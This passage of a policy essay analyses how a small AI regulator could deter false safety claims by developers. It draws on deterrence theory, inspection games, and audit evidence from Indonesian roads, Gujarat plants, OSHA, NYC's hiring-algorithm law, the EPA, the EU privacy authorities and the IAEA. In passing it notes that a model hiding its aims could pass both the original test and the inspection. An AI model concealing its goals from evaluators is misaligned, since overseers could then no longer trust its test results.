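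A reward program also needs staff. In 2024, the SEC's whistleblower office had 18 lawyers and about ten other people, including contractors. Much of their work was assessing claims for awards, of which the SEC received 396 that year. An office that size would take up nearly three quarters of the reference regulator's 40 posts.

An AI regulator that oversees six developers should get far fewer tips than the SEC, but a public form could bring in many more. Spending an hour on each of 15,000 tips would take 1,875 person-days, or 36% of the reference regulator's casework time. A channel for insiders might receive 200 tips. If each took half a day to assess and one in ten led to a ten-day inquiry, the total would be 300 person-days, or about 6% of casework time.

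The regulator should keep insiders' reports separate from general complaints, as the EU does, and group repeated messages from the same sender. It should also be careful about treating a lack of reports as reassuring. For example, the regulator might be 70% confident in a claim that, if false, only one employee would know was false. If that employee would have a 10% chance of reporting it, hearing nothing would raise the regulator's confidence to only about 72%.

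## How often to inspect and how hard to punish

Checks can discourage false claims as well as find them. The standard theory of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in other ways. A company that cares only about its average profit will therefore comply when

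chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating.

Cheating here means knowingly making a false safety claim or skipping a promised test. The penalty is the fine plus everything else the company loses when it gets caught, such as customers or a model it has to recall.

Suppose that a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could gain $100 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught exceeds

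$100 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 6.7%.

With a fine capped at $1 million, as in California, the company would keep $99 million of its $100 million gain even if it were certain to be caught, so no inspection rate can make that fine a deterrent on its own. The cap applies to each violation, but the state would have to prove at least 100 violations for the fines to match the gain.

### The chance of getting caught

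The chance of getting caught is the chance that an inspector looks, multiplied by the chance that the inspector finds the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. The three-year figure assumes the audits are independent, but an auditor who doesn't understand a control will probably miss the fault every year.

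The same work recommends improving detection and choosing controls better rather than hiring more auditors. In the formula, though, doubling the number of controls examined helps exactly as much as doubling the detection rate, so whether the advice is right depends on which is cheaper.

The table applies the split to the $1.5 billion fine.

| Gain from cheating | Chance of getting caught needed | Releases to inspect if inspections find half the faults | Releases to inspect if they find a tenth |
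|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.3% | 2.7% | 13% |
| $100 million | 6.7% | 13% | 67% |
| $500 million | 33% | 67% | Impossible |
| $1 billion | 67% | Impossible | Impossible |

For a gain of $100 million, the reference regulator would have to inspect about 3 of its 24 releases a year with the better method and 16 with the worse one. The detection rate probably matters most for disposition claims, because a model that hides its aims could pass both the original test and the inspection.

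### The limits of large fines

Becker's condition suggests that a government could save money by inspecting very rarely and setting enormous fines, since inspections are expensive and fines cost little to impose. Becker noticed that this creates constant political pressure to spend little on police and compensate with harsh punishment. A legislature that gives an AI regulator the power to impose large fines but only a small staff may be responding to the same pressure.

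Inspecting rarely and punishing heavily deters less than the expected penalty implies. Becker cites data on seven serious crimes in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the sentence. He infers that offenders like risk. Some executives racing to build the best model may also like risk, but data on crimes such as burglary and car theft are weak evidence about them.

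A fine also cannot take more than a company has. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the maximum legal penalty. A developer that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has little more to lose by cheating. Fines based on turnover can also be too small to deter a young company, which may have far more to gain in future sales than it earns now. A company with revenue of $500 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million in the EU.

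Authorities may be reluctant to impose a very large fine. Becker makes this point about judges and juries, noting that English law once prescribed death for many lesser crimes but courts seldom carried it out. If an authority would impose a $150 million fine in 80% of proven cases but a $1.5 billion fine in only 8%, raising the fine tenfold would leave the average penalty unchanged at $120 million.

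No fine can reverse a catastrophe. Suppose that skipping a test adds a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, or $1 billion on average. If the company has a 6.7% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be $15 billion for the expected penalty to equal the expected damage. That is ten times the EU maximum in this example. For the most dangerous models, a check before release is worth much more than a penalty afterwards. Penalties also do little to prevent false claims that a company believes, although they give it a reason to check its own work.

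### Why inspections should be unpredictable

A company adjusts its behaviour to the inspections it expects, while the regulator plans inspections around the cheating it expects. Game theorists began studying this problem in the 1960s for arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications, including auditing and environmental monitoring.

A simple case is ticket inspection on public transport. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that passengers have no reason to prefer paying or dodging when the chance of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, that chance is 5%. Munich's real figures roughly fitted the formula, yet its inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and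 got away.

The next table uses the same method, gain and fine to show the payoffs for one AI release, in millions of dollars. An inspection costs $1 million, about the price of a moderate (AAL-2) audit, and always finds cheating in time to prevent harm. Undetected cheating does $50 million of harm on average.

| | Company complies | Company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, company 0 | Regulator −1, company −1,400 |
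| Regulator doesn't inspect | Regulator 0, company 0 | Regulator −50, company +100 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the company always complies, the regulator saves money by not inspecting. The company then does better by cheating, which makes inspection worthwhile again, and so on. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. If the regulator inspects with probability p, the company is indifferent when

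100(1 − p) − 1,400p = 0, so p = 100/1,500 ≈ 6.7%.

If the company cheats with probability q, the regulator is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the expected harm from not inspecting:

1 = 50q, so q = 2%.

The regulator inspects one release in 15 and the company cheats on one in 50. The equation for the cheating rate does not include the fine. If the fine doubled, the company would grow more cautious, the regulator would respond by inspecting half as often, and the rate of cheating would stay at 2%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it summarises, higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts. Larger fines therefore probably reduce cheating somewhat, provided that the regulator doesn't stop inspecting because of them.

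If the regulator publicly commits in advance to inspecting 7% of releases at random, and the company believes it, the company no longer gains by cheating and so complies. The commitment cuts the regulator's average cost per release, counting both inspections and harm, from $1 million to $70,000, even though the number of inspections hardly changes.

Once every company complies, inspections seem to be a waste of money, and a regulator with a tight budget will want to skip them. It could commit itself to inspecting by choosing which releases to inspect in a public lottery. It could also write a secret schedule, publish the schedule's hash (a digital fingerprint) at the start of the year and reveal the schedule at the end, so that anyone could check that the regulator had followed it.

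Avenhaus shows that if inspections sometimes accuse honest companies, full compliance is no longer stable unless the inspector credibly announces a policy beforehand. These false alarms also reduce the reward for honesty. If inspections catch half of cheats but wrongly impose the same fine on a tenth of honest companies, cheating raises an inspected company's chance of being fined by 40 percentage points instead of 50, so the regulator has to inspect 17% of releases instead of 13%.

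### A rate or a quota

A regulator might prefer to promise each developer one inspection a year because this is easy to budget for, but once the inspection is over, the developer knows it won't be inspected again that year.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of opportunities to cheat. With one inspection left for n releases, and inspections that always find cheating, the best chance of using it on the next release is

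1/(n + b),

where b is the company's net loss if it gets caught, divided by its gain if it doesn't. In the example, b is 1,400 ÷ 100 = 14. A developer with four releases a year therefore faces a 1 in 18 chance of inspection on the first, 1 in 17 on the second and 1 in 16 on the third. If the inspector still hasn't come, the fourth release gets a certain inspection. The regulator ends up saving the visit for the last release five times in six, because the threat disappears once it uses the inspection.

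This schedule is practical because it doesn't depend on how often the company has already cheated, which the regulator can't know. But a separate 7% chance of inspection for each release works better here. It deters cheating on all four releases and uses an average of only 0.28 inspections per developer a year.

Choosing inspections by an independent draw for each release makes spending less predictable, though pooling the developers helps. If inspections find half of faults, the regulator needs to give each of its 24 releases a 13.3% chance of inspection, which averages 3.2 inspections a year. Its $5 million for computing and contractors could pay for five inspections at $1 million each, which would be enough in about 91% of years. A year with five or more inspections would leave nothing for red-teaming, so the regulator would do well to use its own staff for part of the work.

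### Audits of Indonesian roads

These models assume that companies calculate and that inspections lead to penalties. Field experiments show what happens when neither is guaranteed.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken had officials tell randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come. After the roads were finished, a separate team of engineers dug samples from them and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had really cost.

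In villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but the difference on a broader measure that included culverts and retaining walls met it. The two percentages are less certain than the difference between them, because the engineers had to estimate how much sand and gravel builders lose in normal construction.

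A 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit cut the missing money by only about 30%. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural lapses, such as missing receipts or a badly kept ledger, that could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main sanction was that auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Audits seem to have worked much better where somebody could act on the findings. Olken estimates that they reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

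An audit of an AI developer would probably also find more missing records than proof of lying. Procedural findings could matter more there, because a company's departure from its own framework by itself violates SB 53, though the small fine would still limit their effect.

Olken found some signs that officials switched to another kind of abuse. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and the auditors did not check who got the jobs. Some of these relatives may have been good workers, however. AI developers could respond similarly, for example by moving risky work from public releases to internal models that the regulator doesn't inspect.

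Olken also tested public monitoring by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%. Less of the wage money went missing, but losses on materials, which made up most of the spending, did not fall. Villagers apparently watched the money due to them personally. A regulator that relies on customer complaints can expect to hear more about faults that cost those customers money than about risks that fall on everyone.

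### Random and targeted inspections

In an experiment covering 960 heavily polluting plants, a pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether more inspections would help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes the design. The regulator randomly assigned 481 of the plants to extra inspections. Each of these got at least one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not choose which of them received the extra visits.

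*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly, although the number of inspections more than doubled. An earlier version of the paper found that the treated plants were also more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. The inspectors were finding violations, but most plants faced few consequences because the regulator reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters.

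When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, which suggests that better monitoring would have further improved its choices.

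*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, with no discernible effect on sales, employment or survival. Random selection matters here because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident, and injuries there would probably fall back to normal even without an inspection.

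The two results are compatible. Some employers in California may not have known about a hazard that was cheap to fix, so a visit could help even without a large penalty. But pollution control is expensive, and a plant that already knows it is over the limit learns nothing useful from an inspector. Similarly, random checks of AI developers might do a lot to correct honest mistakes, such as a filter that has stopped working, but less to change a decision that makes the company money.

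A regulator should therefore target most of its deep inspections and choose the rest at random. Avenhaus notes that in arms control models, the inspector should put more effort where there is more to gain from cheating. For AI, that might mean a model close to a danger threshold or a release that a company has rushed to match a competitor. But if the regulator inspects only suspicious releases, a company can escape inspection by learning to avoid suspicion.

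Random inspections give every release some chance of being inspected, and they also show whether targeting works. If they find faults as often as targeted inspections do, the regulator's criteria for suspicion are no better than chance at picking out faulty releases.

### Publicity

Olken's village meetings suggest that public exposure can make up for weak legal penalties. The best evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which in 2009 began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious violations. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), a case qualified if the fine was at least $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

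The threshold created a natural experiment, because workplaces fined slightly more than $40,000 probably resemble those fined slightly less, but only those above the threshold got a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the two groups and found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance. The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their workers.

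OSHA had to inspect a workplace before it had a violation to publicise, so a regulator can't replace 210 inspections with publicity alone. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes in a summary that weaker unions and weaker local newspapers could reduce the effect of publicity, although workers now also use social media to publicise bad practices.

For an AI regulator with small fines, publicity may provide most of the penalty. If a company would gain $100 million by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of getting caught, deterring it requires an expected loss of more than $1 billion when caught. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of that. The rest would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits and departing researchers, which requires the regulator to publish what it found. Losing researchers may matter most, because developers compete hard for them and some have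 already resigned over safety.

### Six developers instead of hundreds of firms

Johnson's figure of 210 will not carry over to frontier AI. One press release could influence many similar workplaces, whereas an AI regulator that exposes one of six developers has only five others to deter. Those five already follow each other's troubles closely. An official finding would add the most when it reveals something journalists could not have discovered, such as a test the company never ran.

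The problem of coverage is also different. Gujarat's inspectors could not visit every plant as often as the rules required, but the reference regulator can read the documents for all 24 releases. What it lacks is a high chance of finding the fault. Suppose that document review catches 5% of deliberate cheating, which is too little to deter a $100 million gain even with the $1.5 billion fine. Adding random deep inspections of one release in eight, each with a 50% chance of finding the fault, raises the total to

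1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.5) ≈ 11%.

Three deep inspections a year would therefore be enough in this case, but not if the company stood to gain $500 million. Nobody outside the company knows how much it would gain by releasing a model a month early, so the regulator should probably assume a large gain when the company is close behind a rival.

Surprise inspections are harder for a model release than for a factory, because an evaluator needs weeks of access to the model and the developer soon knows that an inspection is under way. The regulator can still avoid revealing in advance which test reports, computing jobs or log entries it will ask for. A developer with 100,000 log entries cannot tidy up all of them beforehand, so the case for random selection is stronger for records than for whole releases.

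The regulator will also struggle to tell whether deterrence is working. Olken could compare hundreds of villages, but a regulator that makes three inspections a year will have very little data. Even if a third of releases involved cheating and each inspection had a 50% chance of finding it, the regulator would find nothing in about 58% of years. It could easily mistake those results for good behaviour and cut inspections.

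One advantage of regulating the same small group of companies every year is that the regulator can respond to a violation by inspecting the violator more often, as inspectors in von Stengel's model would do with an identified cheat. A developer with four releases a year might prefer a modest fine to several years of close inspection.

The regulator must also keep enough of its budget to defend a penalty that a company contests. A single long investigation could take up a tenth of its casework for the year, and a company facing a $1.5 billion fine could spend far more on lawyers than the investigation costs the regulator. If the regulator commits all its staff to inspections, companies may reasonably conclude that it could not pursue a case even if it found a violation.

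## Regulators elsewhere that were given duties without money

When legislators impose a legal duty on a regulator without paying for it, they create an unfunded mandate. A regulator that can't afford all its duties has to neglect some, and it seldom announces which. In several fields, auditors have later worked out what the regulator stopped doing and what it missed as a result.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

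New York's case is the closest to AI safety. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city's *Local Law 144* (2021) as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,500.

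The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The law's text provides no money or staff for enforcement and doesn't require employers to send their audits to the city. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, so the department had no list of companies that ought to comply. Only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. An outsider could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or using exempt tools.

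The law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but it cited limited resources and relied mainly on complaints instead, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their annual audits, and it did not follow up leads from federal discrimination cases.

Relying on complaints costs a regulator little, but it works only if people can make them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to take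 the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

The department did examine the published audits of 32 companies, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and each was at a different company, the department cleared 31 companies, 16 of which were at fault. Learning that a company had passed would then raise the probability that it complied from 47% (15 of 32) to 48% (15 of 31). The department may have missed fewer companies than this, since some may have had several violations, but passing its review was still almost no evidence of compliance.

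The choice of companies was arguably a worse flaw. The department took the 32 from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and never examined those that had published nothing.

A lack of money doesn't explain all of this. The department had written an enforcement workbook for its staff, and the city's technology office could have given expert advice, but the reviewers used neither. The reviewers also had little to measure an audit against. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

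The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. It maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although it had done little to look for any.

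WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new mayor has since expanded the department's budget and staff, that the department has a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Extra analysts may help less with enforcing Local Law 144, because a delivery platform has pay records to analyse, while an employer that ignores the audit rule may have produced no record. The city's oversight of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. In August 2026, the Comptroller's office found that this oversight still depended on voluntary risk assessments and on agencies reporting which tools they used, according to City & State (2026).

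### Chemical reviews in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a much stronger legal position. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency objected. The EPA made a formal decision on only about a fifth of the notices. In 2016, Congress barred companies from starting until the EPA has decided what risk the chemical poses, normally within 90 days. Congress also set deadlines for re-examining chemicals already in use, beginning with ten that included asbestos.

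GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the programme's appropriations had stayed roughly level for six years despite its new duties. The responsible office had about 300 staff in 2018 and 305 in 2022, when the EPA estimated that it needed 374. The shortage of specialists was far worse. In June 2022, the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, and every review needs one.

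Manufacturers submitted 519 notices between October 2021 and April 2024, or about 200 a year. Two assessors, each working 220 days a year, would have had just over two days between them for each notice. That doesn't count the time needed for exemption requests, of which there were at least as many. Contractors drafted parts of the assessments but couldn't make the decisions.

The EPA dropped its deadlines first. From 2017 to 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10% of new chemical reviews within 90 days. Depending on the year, between 53% and 90% took more than 180 days. The EPA did not regard these reviews as late, because in almost every case the manufacturer had "voluntarily" suspended the 90-day clock. Manufacturers have little reason to refuse a suspension when they cannot sell the product without a decision. The EPA's own records list only 22 missed deadlines in those six years, most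 of them missed by a few days and probably the result of data-entry errors.

Next, the EPA fell behind on writing guidance, which made the backlog worse. EPA officials told GAO that they lacked the people to review chemicals and write guidance at the same time. Manufacturers sent incomplete files, and when the missing information arrived, staff had to rerun their assessments, sometimes repeatedly, which added months to a review. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem. Two weeks spent explaining what a safety report must contain would help with every later report, but no particular company is waiting for the explanation, so it's easy to postpone.

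The EPA's Office of Inspector General received complaints that managers were pressing staff to focus on deadlines rather than risks. It found no evidence that the 90-day limit was an explicit performance standard for employees, but that doesn't rule out informal pressure.

It is harder to say which harmful chemicals the EPA failed to stop, because new chemicals mostly sat waiting for review. The clearer harm came from chemicals already on sale. The EPA finished nine of its first ten evaluations of these late, and by early 2023 it had proposed restrictions on only one of the ten, so people remained exposed to the others. Manufacturers add that new chemicals are often safer than the ones they would replace. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, slow reviews of new chemicals also prolonged people's exposure to older ones.

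In the evaluations it finished, the EPA had generally assumed that workers always had suitable protective equipment and used it. Dropping that assumption later changed some of its conclusions about eight of the ten chemicals. The assumption was a policy choice and may not have been meant to save money, but it had the same effect as accepting a company's process claim without checking.

Auditors and the EPA disagree about the cause of the delays. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the division did not follow seven of 13 standard management practices, including those for gathering and using evidence about its own performance. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, read this as siding with manufacturers against the EPA, which had blamed a lack of staff. But of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, which they blamed partly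 on inadequate staffing and expertise, and nine suggested hiring more reviewers. Poor management and understaffing are also hard to separate, because an agency without spare staff will struggle to do the planning needed to fix a shortage.

The EPA asked for a large budget increase for 2023 and hired more people, although new reviewers needed long training before they could work alone. It finished 32 risk assessments in November 2024 and 56 in December. Even so, the programme stayed on GAO's high-risk list in 2025, according to Bergeson & Campbell. In September 2026, Congress used a stopgap funding law to extend the EPA's authority to charge fees for reviews (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). A month earlier, two campaign groups had sued the agency for approving two new chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval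 of Two New Chemicals*). The EPA also faces complaints from manufacturers when it is slow.

### Data protection authorities in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. National authorities must handle complaints from the public, and can investigate companies and fine them up to 4% of worldwide turnover. When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its European headquarters takes the lead. This "one-stop shop" rule gave Ireland, a country of about five million people, the lead in cases against Google, Meta and TikTok.

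The GDPR requires governments to give their data protection authorities the people and money they need, but doesn't set an amount. In 2020, the browser company Brave counted the authorities' technical specialists and found that only a few countries had more than ten. About half of the authorities had annual budgets of €5 million or less. Ireland's authority was better funded than most, and its budget grew from less than €2 million in 2014 to about €26 million in 2023. That is more than the reference regulator has, but the Irish authority's duties cover every organisation in the country that handles personal data.

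The authorities mostly cut back on investigations that no complaint had prompted. In interviews that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published in 2024, their staff said complaints took up so much time that they could start few inquiries of their own. Unlike New York's department, the authorities couldn't choose whether to rely on complaints, because people who complain have a legal right to a response and can go to court if they don't get one.

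Large cases continued, but slowly. Ireland opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021. It had first proposed a fine of no more than €50 million, but raised it after authorities in other countries objected. Allowing these objections adds months to a case, but it also lets people with a different relationship to the company check the lead authority's work.

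The TikTok inquiry shows that even a well-funded authority can fail to detect errors in a company's account of its own systems. Ireland's authority spent more than three years examining TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. Throughout, TikTok said that it did not store the data on Chinese servers, and the authority relied on that account. In April 2025, shortly before the decision, TikTok disclosed that it had found some European data on servers in China. The authority later opened a second inquiry.

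A single fine of €530 million made up nearly half of the €1.15 billion in fines that European authorities imposed in 2025, according to PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026). The annual total is therefore a poor measure of how much checking the authorities did. The number of cases is a better guide to their workload. They registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2026) from the EDPB, the board that coordinates them.

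The board now runs a shared pool of experts that national authorities can call on for technical help, a sensible response to the shortage that Brave described. In 2025 the EU also adopted a procedural regulation that will set deadlines, normally 12 to 15 months, for cross-border investigations from 2027. The EPA's experience suggests that deadlines without more staff could move the delay to other work, such as inquiries that authorities start on their own.

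### Nuclear inspectors on a nearly flat budget

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had tight budgets for longer than any of these bodies, and it has responded differently. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These checks are called safeguards.

The agency's standard agreement with governments defines the aim as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. It considers detection timely if it comes within about one month for material that could be used directly in a weapon, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched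 uranium. These limits reflect how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon.

From the mid-1980s until about 2003, member states did not let the agency's regular budget grow faster than inflation. They then agreed to an increase for safeguards, but growth since has been modest. In the early 2020s, the regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions, and inspectors made about 3,000 visits a year to more than 1,300 facilities and other sites. The amount of material under safeguards had grown by more than a quarter since 2010.

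The agency first cut back on routine visits to countries where it had the most evidence that nothing was wrong. For countries that grant it wider access and about which it has reached a favourable overall conclusion, it generally allows itself a year instead of three months to detect the diversion of spent fuel. It partly makes up for the lost visits by making the rest unpredictable. The standard agreement lets it carry out some routine inspections without notice. At some fuel factories, the operator records each movement of material in an electronic "mailbox" and can't change the entry later. Inspectors arrive at random times and check whether the declared items are there. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and more than a thousand cameras monitor storage areas and equipment, many of which send data to the agency remotely.

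A stated goal also tells inspectors how much to check. Suppose that a store holds N similar items and that a diverter would have to tamper with d of them to obtain a significant quantity. To have a probability P of picking at least one of those d items, inspectors need to check about

n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/d)).

If the store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, d is 8. A 90% chance of detection requires checking about 250 containers, and a 50% chance requires 83. An agency short of money can use the formula to show its member states how much each budget cut lowers the chance of detection.

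A numerical goal may not be achievable. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the standard deviation of the error in its accounts is 1% of that, or 80 kg, a loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations to be detected 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. That is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Cameras and more frequent accounting help at such plants, but measuring the material once a year clearly isn't enough.

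The agency's worst failures were in places it was not inspecting. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities through the 1980s without finding its weapons programme. Part of the programme was at the same nuclear site, in buildings they did not inspect, and its extent became known after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Libya admitted to its own programme in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that the agency had not known about. In each case the agency could have met its goals for declared material and still missed the undeclared activity.

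After Iraq, the agency negotiated an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared locations and take environmental samples. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for other buildings on a site they are already visiting. But this access depends on a government's consent. Iran stopped applying the agreement in 2021 and had 27 cameras removed the next year. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency knew how much material it had lost track of, while New York's department had no comparable figure for hiring tools.

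### What underfunded regulators fall back on

One might expect regulators without money to fall back on paperwork, complaints and the companies' own tests. The table compares this expectation with the four cases.

| Regulator | Paperwork | Complaints | The inspected party's own tests or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Yes, by choice | Yes, through an auditor the employer finds |
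| EPA, new chemicals | Yes | No | Partly, supplemented by the EPA's own models |
| European privacy authorities | Largely | Yes, by law | Often |
| IAEA | As a starting point | No | No, inspectors take their own measurements |

The guess fits New York well and the privacy authorities fairly well. But much of the regulators' reliance on companies was there from the start. Even if the department had been well funded, Local Law 144 would have left the testing to auditors outside the government. The EPA would also still have begun with the manufacturer's file if it had had more money.

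In these cases, work tends to survive if somebody is waiting for it and can put pressure on the regulator when it doesn't arrive. Manufacturers wait for the EPA's decisions, and complainants wait for the privacy authorities' replies. Nobody in particular waits for guidance, unprompted investigations or a study of why complaints are rare, so regulators cut these first. The IAEA reports the conclusions of its inspections to its member states every year, and they would notice if it had none.

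The EPA is the main exception to the idea that shortages lead to lax checking. It became slow instead, because the law no longer lets a chemical onto the market by default. That rule gives companies a reason to want a better-staffed regulator, as nine of the 19 manufacturers did, but also an equally good reason to press for quick approvals, so it doesn't protect against superficial reviews.

Ireland's experience suggests that money alone is not enough. Its authority had many times its earlier budget and still believed TikTok's account for years. More staff would probably have helped only if some of them had been able to inspect the servers.

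Four cases can't establish a general rule, and three of them are well known because they went badly. Auditors have less to write about when an underfunded regulator does good work. Injuries fell after random inspections in California, which suggests that ordinary enforcement can still do a lot of good.

### How AI differs

The AI laws in the EU, California and New York State mostly resemble New York City's law, not the EPA's, because a developer doesn't need a regulator's approval before releasing a model. A staff shortage at the AI Office would therefore not delay releases, and companies would have no reason to complain about it. If the office follows the pattern, it will keep meeting its deadlines for answering whistleblowers but do fewer of its own evaluations, which are optional.

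The small number of companies should make the work easier. New York's department didn't know which employers used hiring algorithms, but anyone can list the leading AI developers. The reference regulator also has more money per release than the IAEA has per facility. Its $15 million covers 24 releases at $625,000 each, while the IAEA's €150 million covers 1,300 facilities at about €115,000 each. But inspectors can count fuel rods in days with established methods, and nobody has an equally settled way to measure whether a model is deceptive.

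Delay does more damage in AI regulation. A developer with four major releases a year would release two more models before a review as slow as most of the EPA's ended, and about 14 during an inquiry as long as the TikTok case. The EPA could miss its deadlines and still keep an unreviewed chemical off the market, but a late finding about an AI model may concern a product that few people still use.

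Scarce expertise is a problem in both fields, and averages can hide it. The EPA's office had 305 staff but depended on two health assessors for new chemicals. The reference regulator's 14 or so technical experts would have to cover every subject, including biology, cyberattacks and model internals. If two of them were biologists, one resignation would halve the regulator's capacity to judge claims about biological weapons.

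The IAEA's method of setting goals could work for at least one kind of AI claim. A regulator might want a 90% chance of detecting, within three months, enough undeclared computing to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, or about 7 million chip-hours. Suppose a company's records show 100 million chip-hours, divided into 1,000 equal blocks. To hide the training run, the company would have to falsely describe 70 blocks, and the IAEA's formula gives a sample of about 33 blocks to check. At half a day per block, the checks would take 17 person-days. This calculation assumes that a checker would recognise a false description and that the records cover all of the company's chips. Iraq met neither of the corresponding conditions, so the regulator would still need suppliers' bills and insiders' reports to find computing that the company left out of its records.

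## Charging the industry and relying on private auditors

A legislature that won't give a regulator more money can instead charge companies for their own supervision or let private firms do much of the checking. Both methods are starting to appear in AI laws, and other industries have used them for decades.

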